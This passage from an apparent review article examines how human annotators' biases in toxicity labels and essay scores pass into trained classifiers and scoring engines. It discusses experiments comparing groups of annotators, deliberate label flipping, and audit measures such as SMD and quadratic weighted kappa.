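Maurer and colleagues also examined POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language, using models that included features of the texts. In POPQUORN and a hate-speech dataset, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Most clear effects came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words. But some traits mattered in combination with text features or with each other. Older annotators' ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words than younger annotators' ratings. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Two groups can therefore have the same average rating but rate certain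 texts differently, and a model could learn those differences.

Such patterns are hard to establish. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of a large international dataset into two halves that had rated the same comments, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those questions are so close to the rating that they explain little. The researchers' method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it can miss real differences between groups.

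### Disagreement within communities

Members of a community seem the natural people to label language that outsiders misread. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how much members agree about reclaimed slurs, which some people in the targeted group use to express friendship or pride. Six Black annotators judged 100 posts containing the n-word, six LGBTQIA+ annotators judged 100 containing an anti-gay slur, and nine women judged 100 containing the b-word.

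Agreement was low in all three groups. Alpha for whether the word was derogatory was 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the anti-gay slur and 0.33 for the b-word. Readers sometimes disagreed about what a post meant. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the community and then assuming they did not. For the n-word and the anti-gay slur, annotators generally wanted fewer posts reported if the author was a member. In ordinary labelling, annotators often see only the text and have to guess who wrote it, so their labels partly reflect that guess.

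Perspective also receives only the text. For the n-word, the average gap between its "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed otherwise. Its scores were therefore closer to judgements of posts by people outside the group. For the b-word, the gaps were similar, at 0.18 and 0.22.

These figures are rough because, with six annotators, one person's answer changes the share by a sixth. The researchers recruited through networks for people who work in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and did not aim for a representative sample. Still, low agreement among people with similar professional backgrounds suggests that matching annotators to a community will not produce one settled label for each post. Matching may remove misreadings that outsiders share, but a majority vote among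 six members could depend heavily on which six take part.

### Severity and unreliability in essay marking

Essay raters usually have training and detailed guidelines, but their scores also differ. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving examination between 2010 and 2014. Two raters from a pool of 221 secondary school teachers scored each essay out of 50, and the final score was the average. If the two scores differed by more than 10 points, a third rater decided.

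The researchers modelled a rater's score as the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's bias (severity or leniency towards all essays) and random error, rounded to a whole number between 0 and 50. They used the fitted model to simulate how far scores would fall from the essay's true quality with one, two or three raters.

| Raters per essay | Median error | Largest tenth of errors: at least | Median error without severity | Largest tenth without severity: at least |
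|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 points | 7 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 5 points | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 1.67 points | 4 points | 1.33 points | 3.33 points |

With two raters, half of all essays receive a score at least 2 points too high or too low, and a tenth receive one at least 5 points off. Correcting for raters' severity would reduce these figures only to 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the error comes from unreliability. Severity was still fairly stable. Raters' estimated severity in different years correlated at between 0.37 and 0.55, although the essay topic changed every year.

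A student loses the same 5 points whether the cause is random error or a difference in rater severity. Little of either would carry over into a model trained on tens of thousands of these essays, because both largely cancel out when essays go to raters at random.

Raters' severity can still affect the model if certain raters mark certain kinds of essay. Suppose a rater who is 3 points too severe is one of the two raters for every essay from one region. Those essays' labels are then 1.5 points too low on average. If the region's students use distinctive vocabulary, a model can learn to take 1.5 points off essays that contain it.

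The finding that unreliability outweighs bias also leaves out the bias that a scoring model is most likely to inherit. Zupanc and Štrumbelj had to assume that the raters' biases add up to zero, so their analysis cannot detect a bias against a dialect if all the raters have it. If only some raters had it, part of the effect would count as random error, because their statistical model gives each rater one level of severity for all essays.

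The researchers set aside bias based on a writer's gender or ethnicity, arguing that large examinations can deal with it by hiding names. Raters can still notice a writer's dialect when the name is hidden. They may also share a preference about the writing itself. Zupanc and Štrumbelj cite a 2010 study by Rezaei and Lovorn, who found that the mechanics of students' writing influenced raters more than the content did, even when the raters used a scoring guide.

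### Party labels, item order and screen layout

The studies so far mostly compare people who already differ, so they cannot show that a particular attitude or trait causes the difference in scores. Experiments that randomly vary the task give firmer causal evidence. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten coders each classified 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. The researchers attached party names at random and left some statements without one. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as favourable to immigration when it carried the Greens' name, and less likely to classify one as hostile when it carried the name of a populist radical-right party. The second result is surprising if coders assume that parties hold their usual views. Perhaps they expected harsher language from the radical right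 and judged the statement mild by comparison. The names of mainstream parties had no detectable effect.

The wording of a question also affects how people answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites survey research in which people answered differently depending on whether they were asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising. Training annotators does not necessarily make them agree. According to Chance and colleagues, a 2016 study by Waseem found that amateurs labelled more texts as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training. Some researchers have tried to reduce bias by telling annotators an author's likely dialect.

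Annotators can use the texts they have just read as informal examples when judging the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found signs of this in three datasets. Depending on the task, giving a label made annotators more or less likely to give it to the next text, and a poor text could raise or lower the next text's score. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements changed with the order of the texts. Such errors are more likely to cancel out if each annotator sees the texts in a different random order.

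Kern and colleagues tested how the layout of a labelling task affects the labels by randomly assigning 917 Prolific workers to five versions of it. All five used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech and offensive-language questions appeared on one screen. They marked 33.5%, a quarter more, when they answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets before going through them again for offensive language.

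The order of the questions had less consistent effects. When the two questions about a tweet appeared on separate screens, annotators marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 28.2% if it came second. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, the figures were 46.6% and 39.3%. In the versions with two passes through the tweets, annotators marked 59.0% as offensive if they answered that question in the first pass and 54.4% if they answered it in the second. The researchers suggest that annotators may have been less careful in the second pass because they were tired.

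Kern and colleagues trained separate models on the labels from each version to test whether the layouts that changed the share of positive labels also changed the models' decisions.

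## Experiments that change the labels a model is trained on

Differences between annotators matter for automated scoring only if a model learns them. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, the models' predictions differed with the layout annotators had used to label the texts. Changing only the labels comes closest to showing cause and effect, because if two models learn from the same texts by the same procedure, any consistent difference between them must come from the labels.

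In some experiments, researchers sort real labels by who gave them, for instance to train one model on men's ratings and another on women's. In others, they change some of the labels themselves, so they know exactly how much bias they have added.

### Men's and women's toxicity ratings

Binns and colleagues used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, each rated by ten crowdworkers on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Men made up 55.6% of the workers and women 28.6%, and the rest gave no gender or chose "other". The researchers picked gender mainly because it allowed large, balanced samples. They wanted to demonstrate a method rather than draw general conclusions about men and women.

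Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, with an alpha of 0.468 against 0.494. Women's average score for a comment was also 0.043 lower than men's, which probably means that women found comments more toxic, although Binns and colleagues concluded the opposite. The scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to +2 for "very healthy", so a lower score means a more toxic comment. *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* (Excell and Al Moubayed, 2021) found a similar gap of 0.048 in the same collection, where women also labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic. In either direction, the gap is only about 1% of the scale's range.

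To make a training label for a comment from men's ratings, Binns and colleagues averaged ten ratings drawn at random from those men had given it. They drew with replacement, so the same man's rating could count several times. They made labels from women's ratings and from a balanced mix in the same way, and repeated each procedure ten times, producing 30 training sets and 30 classifiers.

Each classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights in a comment and converts the total into a probability that the comment is toxic. The researchers first checked the method by training a model on all the labels together. This model ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 91.4% of the time (a measure called AUC), compared with 96% for the best model of Wulczyn and colleagues.

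The table gives the average true positive rates on comments that the classifiers had not seen.

| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women's | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.453 |
| Men's | 0.420 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| Mixed | 0.452 | 0.498 | 0.546 |

Training on women's labels instead of men's raised the true positive rate by 0.007 on women's test labels and by 0.003 on men's. Testing on men's labels instead of women's raised the rate by 0.040 for the classifiers trained on women's labels and by 0.044 for those trained on men's. If the classifiers had learned distinct male and female standards, those trained on men's labels should have done better on men's test labels, but they did slightly worse.

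The larger gap, between the test sets, may come from random error rather than different standards. A typical comment had about three female raters and five or six male ones. Ten draws from three women mostly repeat the same few opinions, so the women's labels contain more random error and any classifier would match them less closely.

In the study by Binns and colleagues, both sets of classifiers missed more toxic comments when judged by women's labels than by men's. They failed to flag 57% to 58% of the comments that women rated as toxic, and 53% to 54% of those that men did. False positive rates were almost the same, at 2.5% to 2.7% on women's labels and 2.2% to 2.6% on men's. On these figures, a moderation system built this way would leave up more of what women find toxic than of what men do, but would remove hardly any more of what women find acceptable. Binns and colleagues wrote that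 both sets of classifiers could be considered unfair to women, but they attributed this to more false positives rather than more missed comments.

Classifiers trained on mixed labels had the highest true positive rates, but they also flagged more harmless comments, with false positive rates between 3.0% and 4.7%, compared with below 2.8% for the other classifiers. Part of their apparent improvement therefore comes from flagging more comments overall.

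The researchers also compared the weights that the classifiers gave to the most offensive terms. The lists overlapped heavily, but classifiers trained on men's labels generally gave the same words larger weights. Random error in the women's labels could also produce this pattern, because it weakens the link between a word and a label.

### Swearing and the annotator's gender

Excell and Al Moubayed tested whether men and women label different kinds of comment as toxic. They trained BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to predict an annotator's gender from a comment that the annotator had labelled toxic. Half of the labels came from women, but the model predicted "male" 67.7% of the time.

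The more offensive words a comment contained, the less likely the model was to guess that a woman had labelled it (a correlation of −0.378). Men's and women's actual labels differed much less. Comments that men labelled "toxic" contained on average 0.1 more offensive words than those women labelled "toxic", and for "very toxic" the difference was 0.28 words.

The researchers concluded that toxicity models trained on this collection would rely too much on men's opinions. The gender guesses are weak evidence for this conclusion. In the examples they print, the model that guessed gender gave "male" a probability of only 0.53 to 0.56. When a model barely distinguishes two groups, a slight bias toward one is enough to put most of its guesses in that group.

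In their second, more direct experiment, they trained toxicity classifiers on labels from one gender and tested them on labels from both. The classifiers trained on men's labels had a true positive rate of 0.837 on men's labels and 0.768 on women's. Those trained on women's labels had rates of 0.853 on men's labels and 0.799 on women's. As in the earlier study, men's labels were easier to predict, and women's labels were slightly better training data for predicting either gender's labels.

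These rates are much higher than those in the earlier study, at least partly because Excell and Al Moubayed left out comments rated "neither" toxic nor healthy, which are the hardest to classify. They also reported no false positive rates, so it is unclear whether the classifiers trained on women's labels recognised toxicity better or just flagged more comments of every kind. The researchers sampled comments separately for each gender, so the texts could differ as well as the labels.

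They then removed offensive words from the training comments. On test comments with offensive words also removed, the true positive rate rose from 0.679 to 0.814 when training and test labels both came from men, and from 0.650 to 0.766 when both came from women. On ordinary comments, every rate changed by less than 0.01.

The researchers report that removing the words reduced bias by 55.5%, but that figure describes the model that guessed annotators' gender. For the toxicity classifiers, the average gap between true positive rates on men's and women's labels barely changed, from 6.2 to 6.1 percentage points. Removing the words made the classifiers less dependent on swearing but did not bring them closer to women's judgements relative to men's.

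### First language, age and education

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, controlled the texts more strictly. They used the Wikipedia labels for personal attacks, which included demographic details for 2,190 of the annotators. For each trait, they kept only comments that at least six annotators from each of two groups had judged, so both groups' labels covered the same comments. This left smaller datasets, ranging from 2,547 comments for first language to 8,478 for age.

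They trained 20 classifiers for each group using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each classifier, they randomly drew six of the group's annotators per comment. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks according to the reference labels. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

| Training labels from | F1 on the same group's labels | F1 on the other group's labels |
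|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| People under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| People over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| People with high school education or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| People with more education | 0.830 | 0.839 |

For gender, Al Kuwatly and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of classifiers (*p* = 0.83). This agrees with the earlier result for toxicity, where the gender of the people who supplied the training labels also made almost no difference. The researchers, however, thought the two results conflicted and suggested that the difference between the tasks might explain why.

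The other three traits produced significant differences, but not those expected if each model had simply adopted its annotators' standards. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better (0.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels did (0.786). Likewise, labels from people with less education were better training data for predicting the labels of people with more education than the latter group's own labels were.

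One possible explanation is that some groups' labels contain more examples of attacks, or clearer ones. If native speakers recognise insults that others miss, a model using their labels is trained on more positive examples and flags comments more readily. The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did have higher true positive rates on every test set, while false positive rates barely differed. The researchers inferred that native speakers are generally better at identifying attacks, which is plausible, but the study has no independent reference labels to confirm it.

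The very small *p*-values, down to 0.00000001 for age, come from comparing 20 training runs with 20 others, all of which used the same comments and drew on the same limited pool of annotators. More runs could make the *p*-values smaller without adding annotators. The *p*-values are therefore good evidence that these particular sets of labels produce different models, but much weaker evidence about people over 30 in general.

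### How much the training group matters

The next table compares the three studies. All figures are averages in percentage points, calculated from the published results. The last column shows the average score when training and test labels come from the same group, minus the average when they come from different groups. This difference measures how much a model has learned that is specific to the annotators who labeled its training data.

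| Study and trait | Measure | Effect of changing the training group | Effect of changing the test group | Advantage of matching the groups |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binns and colleagues, gender | True positive rate | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Excell and Al Moubayed, gender | True positive rate | 2.3 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Al Kuwatly and colleagues, gender | F1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Al Kuwatly and colleagues, first language | F1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
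| Al Kuwatly and colleagues, age | F1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Al Kuwatly and colleagues, education | F1 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Matching the groups helps in every row, so the models may have learned some of their annotators' standards. But the advantage is at most 1.6 points, and the studies do not rule out chance.

This does not mean that models resist label bias, because men's and women's toxicity scores differed by only about 1% of the scale, which left little bias for the models to learn. Overall rates can also hide a bias against a small class of texts. If annotators from one group mislabelled every comment in a dialect that makes up 1% of the data, a model could learn the mistake perfectly and its overall true positive rate might hardly change. None of the three studies reports results by dialect or topic.

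### Groups that disagree more often

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected short machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women, and added computer-generated conversation around some of the posts. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. The exception was posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

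The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on each set of labels and tested it on 669 posts labeled by group members. Its accuracy was 75.2% when trained on members' labels, 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels, and 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both. Without this training, its accuracy was 64.3%.

Switching from outsiders' to members' labels therefore produced a gain of 2.9 percentage points, or about 19 of the 669 posts. The gain is small compared with the disagreement rate of 27.5%, but with only three people in each group, much of that disagreement probably reflects individual differences. Suvarna and colleagues did not test these models against outsiders' labels, so the gain may not come from the members' own standards. Members' labels might be better training data for predicting anyone's judgements, as native speakers' labels were.

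Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, ran a similar experiment on models that write text instead of scoring it. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers, then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text. The average difference was 0.035 in toxicity scores assigned by another language model.

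All seven models learned from the same ratings, and each participant had rated only five answers. The consistency between models is therefore weak evidence that other men and women would produce the same result.

How the ratings were combined had a larger effect than gender. Compared with untrained models, training on raters' average scores lowered toxicity by 0.229, while training on the majority's choice lowered it by 0.158. Wulczyn and colleagues had also found that the share of annotators who chose each label made better training data than the majority vote. Training only on unanimous ratings lowered toxicity by 0.039, but raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers, so these models had far less training data.

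### Severity and centrality in essay scores

Essay scoring has produced fewer experiments of this kind. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing assessment to study how raters' habits, including severity and centrality (the tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale), affect an engine's scores. They concluded that an engine trained on ratings that show these habits "may replicate these effects", and noted that test developers rarely examine the quality of the ratings used for training.

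One severe rater could lower an engine's scores for every essay. Suppose each training essay has one rater, and one rater scores a random fifth of the essays a full point too low. The average label is then 0.2 points too low, and the engine learns to score every essay about 0.2 points too low. The ranking of students does not change, but some who deserve to pass will fall below a fixed pass mark. Developers can try to prevent this by adjusting scores for each rater's severity before training, and later trials tested that remedy.

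Centrality does narrow the spread of scores. If raters on a six-point scale move every score 40% of the way towards 3.5, an essay worth 6 gets a 5 and an essay worth 1 gets a 2. An engine trained to minimise squared error also compresses scores, even without rater centrality, because when information is imperfect, predictions nearer the average have lower expected error. Developers can widen the spread again by moving the cut points between scores, but cut points matched to raters' own scores, like those of the ACT engine, preserve the raters' centrality.

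In *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, a doctoral dissertation at Washington State University, Iverson (2017) simulated raters with individual biases. He studied how well samples of their scores, like those used to develop scoring engines, recovered students' true ability. He varied the number of available raters, the number of raters per essay and each rater's bias.

The amount of simulated bias did not directly affect how well the samples recovered ability. This does not necessarily contradict Wind and colleagues' findings, because individual raters' biases can offset one another, but habits that raters share cannot. However, two sampling designs based on equal allocation, which takes the same number of cases from each category, recovered ability better than simple random sampling.

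The results also depended on the statistical model used to generate the bias. The two that Iverson tried added drastically different amounts of error to the scores, so a simulation like this is only as informative as its assumptions about how raters make errors. The simulation also examined the training sample, not the output of a scoring engine, and an engine might reduce the sample's errors or add to them.

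### Flipping labels on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiment with artificial bias, in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They used five datasets of tabular records, covering subjects such as income, credit risk and reoffending, and two of medical images, but no text. In each, they identified a disadvantaged group and changed some of its positive labels to negative. A positive label meant an outcome that tends to benefit the person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis that could lead to treatment.

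They flipped 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels. In separate runs, they kept the original labels and removed 20%, 80% or all of the group's examples from training, to compare label bias with under-representation. They did not alter the test data. Their main measure was the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, which is zero when a classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

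The table gives this gap, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and trait | Original data | Group left out | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
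| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (violent crime rate), race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German (credit risk), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
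| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Leaving out the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases. Flipping all of the group's positive labels widened it significantly in six, and usually by much more. Even flipping 20% of those labels widened it significantly in four. Ceccon and colleagues concluded that researchers have overemphasised under-representation and that label bias does more damage.

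The comparison supports that conclusion for these datasets, but the conclusion depends on how similar the groups are. If the same features predict the outcome in both groups, a model loses little when one group is missing from its training data, because it can learn about that group from the other. But a word may be an insult in one community and a greeting in another. A model trained without the second community's comments can't learn the difference, however accurate its other labels are.

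Flipped labels did the most harm where the other features predicted group membership almost perfectly. In the four cases with an AUC above 0.9, flipping every positive label widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47. The gap barely changed in COMPAS and Folktables, where the features were much less predictive of group membership. The mathematics of flipped labels predicts this pattern.

Biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups stays stable. In COMPAS, Folktables and the German credit data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well. A model that can't distinguish the groups penalises both, so a measure of the difference between them misses much of the damage. The researchers found that deleting the features most closely linked to group membership weakened the effect of flipped labels on the gap. This may work partly by spreading the errors over both groups.

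Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a group with biased labels would be better off left out of the training data. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases, but most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for marital status in the income data, where leaving the group out reduced the gap by 0.13. However, it also reduced the gap by 0.07 when no labels were flipped. These results are a reason to check labels before adding more data from a disadvantaged group, but they are not strong evidence for excluding one. The researchers did not compare leaving a group out with correcting its labels.

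### Random flips and real annotators

When researchers add bias artificially, they know which labels they changed, so they can increase the bias in steps and measure the effect of each increase. Comparisons of real annotators don't allow this, because nobody knows for certain which of their labels are wrong. However, the "unbiased" test labels in the flipping experiment were only the original labels, so some of the gaps in the first column of the table may come from bias that was already there.

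The main limitation is that Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fixed share of a group's positive labels regardless of the examples' content, whereas real annotators react to particular words and phrases. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 200 of 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect as toxic. If the errors are random, every kind of comment is labeled toxic about 20% of the time, and a flexible classifier with a threshold of one half should flag none of them. If the 200 are all the comments that contain one dialect word, the classifier can learn to flag every comment with that word, and its false positive rate would be 20% instead of zero, even though the label error rate is the same.

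Randomly flipping 80% or all of a group's positive labels shows how a model responds to extreme bias, but none of the annotator studies found people misjudging texts nearly that often. Researchers therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how much bias existing scoring systems have inherited.

A more realistic experiment would copy the errors that annotators make. Researchers could ask trusted annotators to relabel a sample, identify which text features predict the original annotators' mistakes, and add more mistakes of that kind to the training data in measured amounts. The experiment would not include any bias that the trusted annotators shared with the original ones.

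## How inherited bias is measured when the test labels may be biased too

Auditors usually test a scoring model by comparing its scores with human scores. If the human scorers share a bias with the people who labelled the training data, who are often the same people, the comparison will not reveal that bias.

### A bias that the usual check cannot detect

Suppose two groups of students, A and B, write equally good essays. Each group's essays deserve an average score of 3.5 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Raters take half a point off every essay from group B. A copying model reproduces the raters' scores exactly, while a fair model gives every essay the score it deserves.

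| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average deserved score | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Raters' average score | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Copying model minus raters | 0 | 0 |
| Fair model minus raters | 0 | +0.5 |
| Copying model minus an unbiased panel | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fair model minus an unbiased panel | 0 | 0 |

Suppose human raters score group B's essays half a point too low. The usual check subtracts the raters' average score from the model's average in each group. A model that copies the raters' bias passes this check, while a fair model fails because it scores group B higher than the raters did and so seems to favour that group. The half-point deduction shows up only when an independent panel without the raters' bias scores the same essays.

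A real panel may have some of the same bias. If the model takes *b* points off group B's essays and the panel takes off *c*, the auditor measures a deduction of *b* − *c*. For example, if the panel takes off 0.3 points, the model's 0.5-point deduction looks like 0.2. If the panel is equally harsh to everyone, the harshness cancels when the auditor subtracts the difference between model and panel scores for group A from the same difference for group B.

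### The standardised mean difference

Developers of essay-scoring engines usually report the gap between averages as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / √((*s*ₘ² + *s*ₕ²)/2),

where *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of the machine and human scores. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tests with different scales comparable. For a subgroup, the auditor uses only that subgroup's essays. Against the raters' scores, group B's SMD is 0 for the copying model and +0.5 for the fair one.

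The Texas Education Agency reported scores for a random sample of 29,625 third-grade essays from spring 2024. For writing conventions, human scores averaged 1.54 with a standard deviation of 1.49, and the engine's averaged 1.39 with a standard deviation of 1.37. The engine's average was 0.15 points lower, and dividing that difference by the pooled standard deviation of 1.43 gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about −0.10. Texas accepts values up to 0.15 in either direction. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces this widely used limit to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer.

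An average can hide a bias even when the human scores are sound. If the machine scores a tenth of students half a standard deviation too low, the SMD for all students is only −0.05. If a fifth of a subgroup's members write in a dialect and the machine underscores them by the same amount, the subgroup's SMD is −0.10, which is within the limit.

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes three measures based on individual essays. For the overall score difference, the auditor subtracts the human score from the machine score for each essay and calculates *R*², the share of the variance in these differences that group membership explains. Overall score accuracy uses the squared differences instead, so it can show that a model is less accurate for one group even if its errors for that group cancel out. The conditional score difference compares students with the same human score.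 All three measures are zero for the copying model.

*R*² also depends on the size of the group. Suppose a model takes half a point off each of one group's essays, and its other errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. *R*² is then about 0.08 if the group makes up a fifth of students and 0.01 if it makes up 2%, although each member loses half a point in both cases. The smallest *R*² that *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) reports as a bias is 0.10.

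### Quadratic weighted kappa and its ceiling

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement on individual essays. It is a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement:

QWK = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received *i* from one scorer and *j* from the other, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each score. Under the 2012 framework, a model's QWK with human scores should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.

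The copying model has a QWK of 1. If group B makes up a fifth of students, the fair model's QWK is about 0.98. A developer who chose between them by QWK would pick the biased one, and would have little reason to suspect from the small gap that a fifth of students were losing half a point each.

Random errors by raters also limit the QWK that a model can reach. Uto derives the limit in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* by treating each rater's score as the essay's true score *T* plus an independent error. If true scores have variance σ² and each rater's errors have variance *e*², the average of two raters' scores has variance σ² + *e*²/2. The reliability of that average is the share of its variance that comes from true scores:

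ρ = σ² / (σ² + *e*²/2).

A perfect model would output *T*. The covariance between *T* and the raters' average is σ², because the raters' errors are unrelated to *T*. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, σ and √(σ² + *e*²/2), gives a correlation of √ρ. QWK is close to the correlation when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and lower otherwise. √ρ is therefore also the approximate ceiling for QWK.

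For example, if σ² = 1 and *e*² = 0.5, the reliability is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.89. Two raters would reach a QWK of only 0.67 with each other, because both of their scores contain error. A model with as much random error as one rater would reach 0.73 against the raters' average, so a model can exceed the agreement between two humans without being more accurate than either of them.

Uto calculated these values for two public collections, *ASAP* and *ELLIPSE*, which contains essays by English learners. The table gives averages over essay tasks for *ASAP* and over six aspects of writing for *ELLIPSE*. The results for the strongest models come from earlier studies with slightly different set-ups.

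| Average QWK | *ASAP* | *ELLIPSE* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Expected of a model with one rater's level of error | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Strongest model | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |

The ceiling accounts for random error but not for shared bias. Uto defines an essay's true score as the average over all the raters who might have scored it, so a deduction that they all make becomes part of the true score. In the example with *e*² = 0.5, taking half a point off a fifth of the essays raises the calculated ceiling from 0.894 to 0.898, because the shared deduction makes raters agree slightly more. The copying model could reach that ceiling, but the fair model could reach only 0.88. Uto also warns that if raters share a bias, the real limit may be lower than the calculated one.

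Casabianca and colleagues study another statistic that allows for random error, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between machine scores and true scores to the variance of true scores. They describe a test question on which an engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but reduced the squared error by only 25%. An engine can therefore meet both usual thresholds and still predict true scores poorly. But "true" again means the average human rating, so the copying model would get a perfect result.

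### Audit designs that can reveal a copied bias

To detect a copied bias, an auditor needs either evidence other than the original raters' judgements of the same texts or a way to test those judgements directly. Each design below replaces the assumption that the raters are right with a different assumption.

| Design | Main assumption | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a different group of annotators | The new annotators do not share the bias | Bias common to both groups |
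| Paired texts that differ only in a name or dialect | Both versions deserve the same score | Bias against features that the pairs do not vary |
| A small set scored by experts or many raters | These scorers are less biased than the original raters | Bias that the new scorers share |
| Comparison with an outside outcome | The outcome reflects the same ability equally well in each group | Bias that also affects the outcome |
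| Checks of human ratings before training | The auditor knows how far the groups' scores should differ | Bias that the model acquires elsewhere |

Binns and colleagues tested classifiers against men's and women's ratings separately. This can show that a model is closer to one group's judgements, but not which group is right. Unequal random error in the two groups' labels can produce the same result. Auditors can reduce this problem by using the same number of annotators from each group and by comparing average scores as well as agreement.

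An auditor can measure bias without reference labels by comparing paired texts. If a model gives an essay 3.6 with one name in it and 3.4 with another, changing the name lowers the score by 0.2 points, whatever score the essay deserves. Dialect is harder to test this way. Rewriting a text in another dialect can change its meaning or make it sound unnatural, and some scoring guidelines require standard grammar, so the two versions may not deserve the same score. Changing only the name also can't detect bias against a group's typical topics and vocabulary, because those are the same in both versions.

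A score gap between paired texts does not show where the model learned it, because a language model may have picked up the association from its pretraining text before it saw any human scores. The auditor can have human raters score the same pairs, with each rater seeing only one randomly chosen version of a pair. If the raters' scores show a similar gap, the training labels become a more plausible source.

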